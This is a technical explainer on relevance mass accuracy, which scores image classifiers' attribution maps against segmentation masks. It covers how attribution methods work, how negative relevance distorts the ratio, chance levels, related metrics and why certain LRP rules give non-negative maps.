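# Relevance mass accuracy: scoring attribution maps against segmentation masks, and the role of non-negative explanations

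## What is an attribution map, and why compare it with a mask?

Relevance mass accuracy measures how well an explanation of a neural network's decision about an image points to the right part of that image. The explanation is an attribution map, or heatmap, which gives each pixel a number, its relevance, for its contribution to one output of the network. Someone marks in advance the region where the relevance should lie, and relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total relevance that falls inside it. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced the measure in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, along with a set of computer-generated test images, and compared ten methods of making such maps. Their work is part of explainable AI, which studies how trained models arrive at their outputs.

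### Scores, maps and signs

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image, computes a number called the class score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. For example, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a cat and a dog. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, computes one score for "tiger cat" and another for "boxer". Most classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but attribution methods usually start from the raw score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) preferred the raw score for visualising the classes a network has learned, because the probability of a class can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall.

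An attribution map explains one score at a time, so the photograph has a "tiger cat" map and a "boxer" map, and a good method should make them differ. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) splits the output into pixel relevances that approximately add up to it. Positive relevance is usually read as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. If the "tiger cat" score is 6, a signed map might put +10 on the cat, −4 on the dog because its muzzle lowered the score, and nothing on the background. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies such maps to microscope images of tissue, with positive values in red and negative values in blue. Relevance mass accuracy divides by the map's total, which is unsuitable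 when values such as +10 and −4 partly cancel, so the measure needs a non-negative map, meaning one with no values below zero.

The meaning of a negative value, however, depends on the method and the images. It can be evidence against the class, but some maps record only which way the score would move if a pixel became brighter. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain that a white ball on a dark background would have positive values in such a map, while a dark ball on a bright background would have negative ones, even though the pixels are evidence for a ball in both cases. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, but that positive values did indicate the class for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard collection.

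Most methods produce a separate relevance for each of a pixel's red, green and blue values, so these three relevances have to be combined into one. This step is called channel pooling.

### How the methods work

The gradient map consists of the derivatives of the class score with respect to the input values. Each derivative measures how strongly a tiny change in its input value would change the score. Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the input value itself. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, each product would be the amount that pixel added to the sum. The drawback, as Smilkov and colleagues point out, is that an input of zero always gets zero relevance. If black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

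Derivatives also differ sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. VarGrad takes the variance of those maps instead of the mean, so its values cannot be negative.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with a different weakness. A feature may matter a great deal and yet have a derivative of zero, because the score has already levelled off. Their example is a function of one variable, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the input has plainly raised the output. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a neutral baseline image x′, often a black one, to the actual image x, and accumulates the gradients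 on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The relevances always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

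Deconvnet and Guided Backprop change the backward calculation of the gradient at the network's ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary gradient flows back through a ReLU only where the unit's input was positive. Deconvnet, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), drops that condition and instead passes back only positive signals. Guided Backprop, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, passes back a signal only where both the signal and the unit's input are positive.

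Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids (14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe), each responding to some feature. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without that step, the map sometimes spread beyond the target class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to recover fine detail.

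Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach and colleagues, starts with the output score and propagates it backward layer by layer. Each neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons that fed it, by one of several rules, so that the total stays the same. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that passes probabilities down only through connections with positive weights, so its values are never negative.

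*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces KernelSHAP, which needs no access to the inside of the network. The method removes pieces of the input (for an image, patches of neighbouring pixels) in many combinations, records the output each time and fits a weighted linear regression. The coefficients estimate Shapley values, which in game theory credit each player with an average of the differences that player makes to every possible team.

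### Why inspection by eye fails

These methods produce visibly different maps for the image of the cat and dog. The map that neatly covers the cat may be a worse explanation than a messier one, even though it is the natural one to prefer. Smilkov and colleagues concede that nobody can say in advance whether the scattered specks in a raw gradient map are an artefact or mark pixels that matter to the network.

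Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging attribution maps by eye can be misleading. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained network, produced images strikingly similar to some attribution maps. They then replaced the learned weights of a trained ImageNet network with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the Guided Backprop maps stayed the same throughout. With Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

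In that experiment, when pixels were ranked by absolute value, the rankings for Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input stayed similar to the originals. When pixels were ranked by signed value, the rankings lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This suggests that much of the effect of the learned weights was in the signs, which matters for any measure that needs non-negative maps because taking absolute values discards them.

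In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. A network trained this way learns nothing general about what a zero looks like, yet its Guided Backprop map still showed positive relevance across most of a handwritten zero. An analyst who saw only that map would have had no reason to suspect that the network had memorised its labels.

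A map that looks wrong is just as hard to interpret. If the "tiger cat" map highlights the dog, the method may be at fault, or the network may have used the dog. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish a model's errors from the method's, so they turned to mathematical axioms. Comparing methods does not resolve this either. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) report in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that the methods disagree with one another, and that brain-imaging researchers have no agreed way to validate them.

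### The mask as an answer key

A segmentation mask provides a more objective standard than taste for judging attribution maps. It lists the pixels that belong to an object, such as a cat, so it follows the object's outline, whereas a bounding box would also include much of the background. When a mask marks the region an explanation should highlight, it serves as a ground-truth mask, and a program can grade thousands of maps against such masks without anyone looking at a picture.

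People have to draw the outlines of objects in photographs, but Arras and colleagues got theirs from the software that made their images. They rendered each scene of coloured solids a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for every object, which gives the exact pixels of each. Their network answers questions about the scene, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the mask for that question contains only the sphere.

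All mask-based measures assume that the network used the marked region, but the mask records only where the object is. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 against a measure very similar to relevance mass accuracy, the percentage of attribution inside a hand-drawn box. Their counterexample was a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels of the leaf, which may well have helped the classifier.

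A worse case is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, which Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) recall in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*. An accurate map of that classifier would highlight the snow and fail any test against a mask of the animal, while a method that outlines the animal no matter what the network does would pass. Zhang and colleagues list among their failures a map for "sink" that highlighted the tap. They explain that taps and sinks often appear together. If the network did learn to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was correct and should not have been counted as a failure.

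Synthetic scenes reduce this risk. In the scenes used by Arras and colleagues, all the objects stand on the same plain grey surface, so the background gives no clue to the answer, and the question determines which of the three to ten objects should count. That makes the assumption far more plausible than it is for photographs, where a classifier can rely heavily on context. Arras and colleagues cite networks that missed a cow on a beach and found a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape.

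### Overlap and pointing

Researchers compared maps with marked objects long before 2020, mostly by turning the map into a region. The usual method is to keep the pixels above some threshold, draw a box around them and compute the intersection over union with the true box. This is the number of pixels in both boxes divided by the number in at least one. A common pass mark is 0.5.

The choice of threshold varies. Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 15% of the map's maximum, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a multiple of the map's mean, tuned for each method, with values from 0 to 5. A more serious problem is that a map can reach a high overlap only by filling the object. Suppose the cat covers 1,000 pixels and the network recognises it by its face, which covers 200. A map that covers exactly the face has an intersection over union of 200/1,000, or 0.2, with the cat's mask. It fails even though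 all its relevance is on the cat. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues recognised that their maps might catch only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used colour to spread the highlighted region over the rest before drawing a box. This helps to find the object, but the expanded region is no longer the original map.

Zhang and colleagues' pointing game does not require the map to cover the whole object. It counts a hit if the map's highest point lies on an object of the right class, with a margin of 15 pixels in their version. The game is easy when objects are large and central. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test collection, and 42.6% on a harder subset with smaller objects and at least one distracting class. The game also ignores everything in the map except its peak, so a map that peaks on the cat counts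 as a hit even if most of the remaining relevance lies on the dog.

Two versions of Excitation Backprop, tested in the same paper, show how much the choice of measure matters. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant" and keeps the positive values, which tends to leave only the most distinctive part of the animal. With the GoogleNet network, it beat the plain version in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, 85.1% to 79.3%. The plain version did better in a box-overlap test on ImageNet, where it put the box in the wrong place for 38.7% of images, the lowest error of all the methods compared, against 57.0% for the contrastive version. The two tests used different photographs, but Zhang and colleagues attributed the reversal to the box-overlap task, which favours maps that cover the whole object.

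Arras and colleagues set out to fix this fault. They ask only that most of the relevance lie on the object, however it spreads within the outline, and they use the map's values without a threshold. The map that lies entirely on the cat's face has an overlap of 0.2 but a relevance mass accuracy of 1.

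## How is relevance mass accuracy computed?

The last step in computing relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is a single division. Most of the decisions that affect the result come before it.

### From the network's output to a score

The first decision is which output to explain. Arras and colleagues explained the answer that the network actually gave. When they tuned the methods, they used only questions it had answered correctly, because a wrong answer can mean that the network relied on an object outside the mask. In one example, the question asks for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, but the network answered "brown", apparently because it had relied on a small brown cylinder instead. Every map scored 0.0 against the ball's mask, even though the maps may have correctly shown what the network relied on. A wrong answer doesn't always have this effect. When the network called a small red ball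 brown, the LRP map still had 0.88 of its relevance on the ball, so the network had probably found the right object but got its colour wrong.

The next step is to compute the attribution map and reduce it to one non-negative value per pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten channel pooling rules for this. Arras's *Code to evaluate XAI explanation methods* implements six of them and stops if the pooled map contains a negative value.

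The mask must then have the same size as the map. The CLEVR images measure 320 by 480 pixels, but the network takes images of 128 by 128. Arras and colleagues shrank the masks with the same operation as the images, which blurs the edges, and then counted every non-zero pixel as part of the mask, so the final mask includes the object's blurred rim. This matters most for small objects, which cover 189 pixels on average after resizing. In a disc of that size, the outermost ring of pixels makes up about a quarter of the area, so the score of a method that mainly highlights edges could change a good deal depending on whether the mask includes the rim.

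Now comes the division. If M is the set of pixels in the mask, N is the number of pixels in the image and R_p is the relevance of pixel p, then

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}{\sum_{p=1}^{N} R_p}$$

The score ranges from 0, when no relevance falls inside the mask, to 1, when all of it does. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) writes the division as multiplication by one over the total, which is equivalent to scaling the map so that its values sum to 1. The scaled map can be read as a probability distribution over pixels, and RMA is then the probability that a pixel drawn from it lies in the mask. Multiplying a whole map by a positive constant therefore does not change its score.

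### Relevance rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues proposed a second measure alongside it, relevance rank accuracy (RRA), which uses only the order of the pixels. If the mask has K pixels, take the K pixels with the highest relevance and count how many of them lie in the mask:

$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_{\text{top } K} \cap M|}{K}$$

The two measures can differ widely for the same map. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a cat covers 1,000 of them. A map gives each cat pixel a relevance of 1 and each background pixel 0, except for one stray background pixel with a relevance of 1,000. The stray pixel holds half of the total relevance, so RMA is 0.5. RRA is 0.999, because the stray pixel takes only one of the top 1,000 places. Arras and colleagues found that mass scores varied more from image to image than rank scores, and attributed this to the mass scores' sensitivity to a few extreme values.

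Only mass accuracy is fully free of the demand that a map fill the object, although Arras and colleagues present both measures that way. The map that lies entirely on the cat's face has an RMA of 1, but its RRA depends on how the program breaks ties. Its top 1,000 pixels consist of the 200 face pixels and 800 pixels with zero relevance. RRA is 1 if the program happens to pick all 800 from the rest of the cat, 0.2 if it picks them all from the background, and about 0.27 on average if it picks at random. A map is sure of a perfect RRA only if every pixel of the object outranks every pixel outside it.

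Such ties are common in maps with large areas of zeros or with one value for a whole patch. The definition by Arras and colleagues uses strict inequalities, which assumes that no two pixels have the same relevance. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which applies RRA to expert-drawn masks, allows equal values, but then the top K pixels are no longer a unique set. (It also adds a measure called Dual-Polarity Precision, which considers negative evidence as well.) In the code by Arras, the order in which the sorting routine leaves tied pixels determines which of them are included in the top K.

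### Averaging, and maps with no relevance

The code computes a ratio for each image and scores a method by the mean of these ratios, so each image counts equally. Summing the relevance of all images before dividing would let images with large class scores dominate, although the size of the score doesn't indicate where the relevance lies. For example, if one map has 9 of its 10 units of relevance in the mask and another has 10 of its 100, the mean of the two ratios is 0.5, but the combined ratio is 19/110, or about 0.17.

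The code also reports the median, the standard deviation and several percentiles, which can show patterns that the mean alone does not. On the questions about a single object, Grad-CAM had a mean rank accuracy of 0.17 but a median of 0.01. Almost none of its top pixels were on the object for half of the questions, but it did much better on others.

RMA is undefined for a map that is zero everywhere, because the division becomes 0/0. Grad-CAM sometimes produces such a map. It discards negative values, so nothing remains if the weighted sum of its grids is negative in every cell. Arras and colleagues excluded these cases. The published code halts on them, because the division produces "not a number", which fails the check that the score lies between 0 and 1.

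Leaving out images with empty maps can inflate a method's score. Suppose a method produces an empty map for 20 of 100 images and averages 0.5 on the other 80. Its score is 0.5 if the empty maps are ignored and 0.4 if they count as zero. Neither choice is obviously right, since an empty map highlights no wrong pixels but also explains nothing. Under either rule, evaluators should report the number of empty maps and compare methods on the same images. The same applies to other exclusions. For example, Arras and colleagues dropped Integrated Gradients cases in which the numerical approximation of the integral had a relative error of 0.01 or more.

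### Why negative values break the ratio

Suppose an image has four pixels, two inside the mask with relevances +6 and −2, and two outside it with relevances +3 and −4. The relevances sum to 4 inside the mask and 3 overall, so the formula gives 4/3. A region cannot contain 133% of the relevance, so this number is not a share. The negative values shrink the denominator by cancelling positive values in the sum, even though that positive relevance is still in the map.

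The score can also change sharply while the relevance inside the mask stays the same. If the −4 becomes −6, the total falls to 1 and the score rises to 4. At −7 the total is 0 and the score is undefined, and at −8 the score is −4. If the −4 becomes −2, the score is 4/5, which looks valid. A program that only checks for scores outside the range from 0 to 1 would therefore miss many of the faulty ones.

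The signed total is meaningful for some methods. For Integrated Gradients, for example, it equals the change in output from the baseline. But evidence for and against the class cancels out in this total, so two maps with the same total can contain very different amounts of relevance.

There are several ways to get rid of the negative values, and they give different scores for the same four pixels:

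| Treatment of the values | Sum inside | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 4 | 3 | 4/3 (1.33) |
| Set negative values to zero | 6 | 9 | 6/9 (0.67) |
| Take absolute values | 8 | 15 | 8/15 (0.53) |
| Square the values | 40 | 65 | 40/65 (0.62) |
| Add 4 to every value | 12 | 19 | 12/19 (0.63) |

Setting negative values to zero restricts the measure to evidence for the class, while taking absolute values also counts evidence against it. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, the "tiger cat" map had +10 on the cat and −4 on the dog. It scores 1 against the cat's mask with negative values set to zero, and 10/14, or 0.71, with absolute values. The second score is lower because the map shows, perhaps correctly, that the dog's muzzle counted against "tiger cat". Squaring also counts both kinds of evidence but gives large values more weight.

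Adding a constant to a map until its lowest value is zero, as in the last row of the table, is a common way to prepare it for display, but it is a mistake before computing RMA. If every value goes up by c, the sum inside the mask grows by cK and the total by cN, which pulls the score towards K/N regardless of what the map contains. Suppose that in the 10,000-pixel image, each of the 1,000 cat pixels has a relevance of +1, one background pixel has −1, and the rest have 0. Setting the negative value to zero gives a score of 1. Adding 1 everywhere gives 2,000/10,999, or 0.18, because the 8,999 background pixels that had no relevance now have a relevance of 1 each.

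Rank accuracy is more robust here. In the four-pixel example, K is 2, and one of the top two pixels lies in the mask under every treatment in the table, so RRA is always 1/2. Removing the signs can still change the ranking in other maps, because a strongly negative pixel moves from the bottom to the top. Once the values are non-negative, squaring them doesn't change their order, so RRA stays the same.

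### What a map scores by chance

A map with the same positive relevance r at every pixel contains no information about the image. Its sum inside the mask is Kr and its total is Nr, so its RMA is K/N, the fraction of the image that the mask covers, which we call the mask share. Random noise has the same RMA on average. If the pixel values are positive and drawn independently from the same distribution, each pixel has an expected share of 1/N of the total, so the K pixels in the mask have an expected share of K/N. A random ordering of the pixels also has an expected RRA of K/N.

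The mask share differs a great deal between masks, even within one benchmark. These figures follow from the mask sizes that Arras and colleagues give for their simple questions, in images of 16,384 pixels:

| Mask | Average pixels in the mask | RMA of a uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| The target object, if small | 189 | 0.012 |
| The target object, if large | 679 | 0.041 |
| The target object, all questions | 428 | 0.026 |
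| All objects in the scene | 2,654 | 0.162 |

An RMA of 0.5 is therefore about 19 times the chance level when the mask contains only the target object, but only about three times the chance level when it contains every object in the scene. Single targets range from 40 to 2,040 pixels, so the chance level can be 50 times as high for one question as for another. This makes a published score hard to interpret unless the mask share is reported with it.

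Dividing each score by its mask share would put the chance level at 1 for every image, but the highest possible value would then be N/K, which is about 410 for the smallest target and 8 for the largest. A few tiny objects could outweigh all the rest in an average of these ratios.

The mask share is also easy to beat in photographs because the subject is often in the middle, as the centre-pointing baseline of Zhang and colleagues showed for the pointing game. If the cat of 1,000 pixels sits in the middle of the 10,000-pixel image, a uniform map scores 0.1. A fixed patch over the central 2,500 pixels that covers the whole cat scores 0.4, although it depends on neither the network nor the image. Such a patch works much less well on CLEVR scenes, where objects are placed at random.

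### Related measures and their treatment of sign

Several measures with other names use the same ratio or one very close to it. The energy-based pointing game, introduced with the attribution method Score-CAM, divides the relevance inside an object's bounding box by the total relevance in the map. Score-CAM, like Grad-CAM, sets negative values to zero, so its maps are always non-negative. Because the box also includes some background, the score for a non-negative map is never lower than its RMA against the object's exact outline, and is often higher.

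Attribution localisation, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues used to compare LRP rules, handles sign explicitly. The PyPI description of Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, defines it as the positive attribution within the target object divided by all positive attribution, and describes RMA in nearly the same words. The four pixels would score 6/9 under both descriptions. Counting only positive attribution is one possible version of the measure by Arras and colleagues, whose pooling rules also include absolute values and squares.

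Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* runs both functions on gradient maps for the same 20 ImageNet photographs. The two scores agree for every image, and they range from 0.001 to 0.994. This confirms that the functions compute the same ratio for these maps, but it does not test how they treat negative values, because the maps are of the type Quantus calls Saliency, which consists of absolute gradients and so is never negative. The agreement holds when attribution localisation's option to account for mask size is off.

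For signed maps, the result can depend on the user's settings. The toolkit prints a warning that RMA is sensitive to whether the user normalises the attributions or takes their absolute values. The Quantus documentation for another mask-based measure shows the usual defaults, with normalisation by the maximum on and absolute values off. Dividing by a positive maximum only rescales the map, so it does not change the score. Taking absolute values changes the result from the 6/9 of the written description to 8/15. A simple precaution is to run the four pixels through the installed version before using it. A result of 0.67 means that the function drops negative values, 0.53 that it uses absolute values, and 1.33 that it adds up signed values and should not receive a signed map.

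The same tutorial gives another reason to test a toolkit first. Its RRA output is 0.00003986 for all 20 photographs, which equals 2 divided by 50,176, the number of pixels in each image. For one of those photographs, a related measure put 99.7% of the top pixels in the mask, and RMA was 0.994. A correct RRA for that map could not be close to zero, so the function must have been faulty or have received its input in the wrong form. Anyone who saw only the averages might have concluded that the maps were poor.

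*xaitimesynth* (2026) presents a toolkit that also applies the measure to time series, where the mask marks a stretch of time steps instead of a region of an image. The toolkit's guide, *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, gives the formula as the sum of the attributions in the mask divided by the sum of all attributions, with a range from 0 to 1. That range holds only for non-negative attributions. For the four signed values, the formula as written again gives 4/3.

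*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) scores attribution maps for medical images by their false positive attribution rate. This is the share of relevance outside the mask, or 1 − RMA, so lower values are better. The study first caps each map at its 99.9th percentile so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate, which can greatly change the score. If each of the cat's 1,000 pixels has a relevance of 1 and five background pixels have 200 each, half of the relevance lies outside the mask and the uncapped rate is 0.5. If the cap reduces those five pixels to 1 each, the rate falls to 5/1,005, or about 0.005. The capped rate is fairer if the five pixels are numerical noise, but if the network really relied on them, the cap has hidden the most important part of the map. The capped rate is comparable with an RMA from another study only if that study also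 capped its maps.

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses RMA together with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which avoids the problem of sign because it accepts signed values. AUC treats the mask as the correct labels and the relevances as predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel in the mask has a higher relevance than a randomly chosen pixel outside it, with ties counting as half. Its chance level is 0.5 for a mask of any size. In the example with four pixels, the +6 exceeds both outside values and the −2 exceeds only the −4, so AUC is 3/4. Like RRA, however, AUC does not account for how much relevance each pixel has. The map with the single stray pixel of 1,000 has an AUC of more than 0.999, although its RMA is 0.5.

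## Why do some relevance-propagation methods give only non-negative maps?

Some forms of LRP never produce negative values because of how they divide relevance among each neuron's inputs. We therefore don't have to remove signs from their maps before computing RMA.

### How relevance moves backward

A typical neuron in an image classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a ReLU. If $a_i$ is the output of neuron i and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron j, then i contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to j, and the output of j is

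$$a_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The output of a ReLU is never negative, but its contribution to the next neuron can be, because the weight can be negative.

LRP starts once the network has computed its output. It sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron to the class score f(x) and then works down through the network one layer at a time. At each neuron, it splits the neuron's relevance into parts, one for each input, which Bach and colleagues call messages. The relevance of a neuron in the layer below is the sum of all the messages that reach it. If the messages from each neuron add up to that neuron's relevance, the total stays the same from layer to layer:

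$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

This property is conservation. A ReLU doesn't affect it, because LRP passes relevance through a ReLU unchanged.

Conservation alone does little to determine where the relevance should go. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) points out that a map could spread f(x) evenly over all pixels, or put all of it on the first pixel, and still conserve relevance. A useful map also needs a sensible rule for splitting each neuron's relevance.

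### Three ways to split the same relevance

Suppose a neuron has no bias, receives contributions of 3, 1 and −1, and has a relevance of 3. The simplest rule splits the relevance in proportion to the contributions. These add up to 3, so the inputs receive relevances of 3, 1 and −1. The third input's relevance is negative because its contribution has the opposite sign to the total.

This rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel out. If the third contribution were −3.9, the sum would be only 0.1, and a relevance of 3 would split into 90, 30 and −117. The ε-rule reduces this problem by moving the denominator away from zero:

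$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_k z_{kj}\big)}\, R_j$$

However, ε absorbs some of the relevance. With ε = 1, the original neuron gives 2.25, 0.75 and −0.75, so a quarter of its relevance disappears. Arras and colleagues set ε to 0.001, which makes the loss negligible in this example. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* reports a value of 1 for the fully connected part of its networks.

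The αβ-rule splits the relevance separately among the positive contributions $z^+$ and the negative contributions $z^-$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The condition α − β = 1 preserves the total relevance when a neuron has contributions of both signs. The α1β0 rule uses only the positive contributions. In the example, these add up to 4, so the first input gets 3/4 of the relevance and the second gets 1/4. The α2β1 rule doubles both shares and gives the third input negative relevance, which keeps the total the same.

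| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε close to 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| α1β0 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| α2β1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 3 |

The third input receives −3 in the last row because β fixes the total negative relevance at each neuron that has any negative contribution. It would have received −3 even if its contribution had been −0.01, so the score doesn't measure how negative the input's contribution was. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, recommend α2β1 for its sharp maps, which work well for many networks. But Montavon and colleagues found that it produced a lot of negative relevance on handwritten digits and that its maps for GoogleNet tended to be too sparse.

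Another option, the γ-rule, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before splitting the relevance in proportion to the contributions. With γ = 1, the example gives about 2.57, 0.86 and −0.43. As γ grows, the result approaches α1β0's, but negative contributions still receive some negative relevance at any finite γ.

### Why α1β0 never produces a negative value

The proof is by induction, from the output down to the pixels. If the explained score is positive, the output neuron's relevance is positive and no neuron in the top layer has negative relevance. Under α1β0, each message to the layer below is a neuron's relevance multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1, so a layer with no negative relevance sends no negative messages. Each neuron below adds up its messages, so its relevance is also non-negative. Repeating this step for each layer shows that no pixel has negative relevance.

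This argument still holds when neurons have biases, but relevance may not be conserved. Arras and colleagues include any positive bias in the denominator of the α1β0 rule. If the example neuron had a bias of 1 and a relevance of 4, its first two inputs would get 2.4 and 0.8, and the bias would absorb the remaining 0.8.

The guarantee depends on using α1β0 in every layer from the output down. Arras and colleagues also tried the ε-rule in the last three layers with α1β0 below them. The ε-rule can give some neurons negative relevance, which α1β0 then passes on to the pixels with its sign unchanged, so the resulting map can have negative values.

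The input layer needs separate attention because pixel values can be negative, for example after subtracting the average colour. The literature often writes α1β0 as the z-plus rule, which multiplies each input by the positive part of its weight. The two are the same when the inputs are non-negative, but a negative pixel value times a positive weight gives a negative share. Montavon and colleagues therefore use the box rule for pixels, which takes into account the lowest and highest values that a pixel can have, $l_i \le 0$ and $h_i \ge 0$. It divides relevance in proportion to

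$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. The first product on the right is non-negative because the pixel is at or above its minimum. In the second, both factors are zero or negative, so their product is also non-negative. The induction therefore extends to the pixels.

The box rule also gives relevance to black pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a black pixel connects to a neuron with weight −2. It contributes 0 × (−2) = 0, so α1β0 gives it nothing, but under the box rule its q is 2. This makes sense because a brighter pixel would have lowered the neuron's output. Arras and colleagues got their best LRP results with the box rule at the input and α1β0 everywhere else.

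### When the explained score is negative

Output neurons usually have no ReLU, so a class score can be negative. Even the highest class score can be negative. If an output neuron receives contributions of 2, 1 and −5, its score is −2, and α1β0 splits this into −1.33, −0.67 and 0. The same induction with the signs reversed shows that no pixel in the resulting map has a positive value.

The signs in this map are misleading. The two inputs that raised the score have negative relevance, and the input that made it negative has zero relevance. The ε-rule handles this case correctly, giving 2, 1 and −5 when ε is close to 0.

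The RMA formula still gives a valid share when applied directly to such a map, because the minus signs in the numerator and denominator cancel. But if the evaluator first sets negative values to zero, the whole map becomes zero and the score is undefined. One solution, used in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024), is to start from the sum of the positive contributions to the score. In the example, this sum is 3, and the relevances become 2, 1 and 0. They no longer add up to the class score, but they correctly show which inputs raised it.

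### Why researchers wanted non-negative relevance

Montavon and colleagues made non-negativity a formal requirement. They call a map conservative if its values add up to f(x), positive if none of its values is negative, and consistent if it is both. They assume that f(x) is never negative and measures how much of an object is present, with 0 meaning the object is absent.

A consistent map must be zero everywhere when the network detects nothing, because non-negative numbers add up to zero only if they are all zero. A map that is only conservative could contain large positive and negative values that cancel out, and so appear to explain an object that the network didn't detect. Because a consistent map is non-negative and sums to f(x), its RMA is the fraction of the class score that it assigns to the masked region.

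But the requirement rests on a strong assumption. Montavon and colleagues state that the model must be "devoid of contradictory evidence". All five of them had also worked on the original LRP paper, published earlier that year, in which Bach and colleagues took a different view. That paper considered a rule that splits relevance according to the absolute size of each contribution, which would give the inputs of the example neuron 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Bach and colleagues objected that every input's relevance would then have the same sign as the output, which is unrealistic for many classification problems. The α1β0 rule gives the third input 0 instead of 0.6, but it also never gives an input relevance of the opposite sign to the output.

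Bach and colleagues and Montavon and colleagues interpret the classifier's score differently. For Bach and colleagues, a score of 0 means that the classifier is maximally uncertain and a negative score means that the object is absent, so evidence can point either way. Montavon and colleagues assume that 0 already means absence, so they don't need negative scores. They trained small networks to fit this assumption. Each network saw two handwritten digits side by side and learned to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. They also kept the biases of the one-layer version at or below zero. Ordinary classifiers meet neither condition, so the proofs don't cover them, although Montavon and colleagues also applied the same rules to two ImageNet networks. Arras and colleagues suggest training a network with negative biases and positive outputs on their questions, to see whether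 its LRP maps score better.

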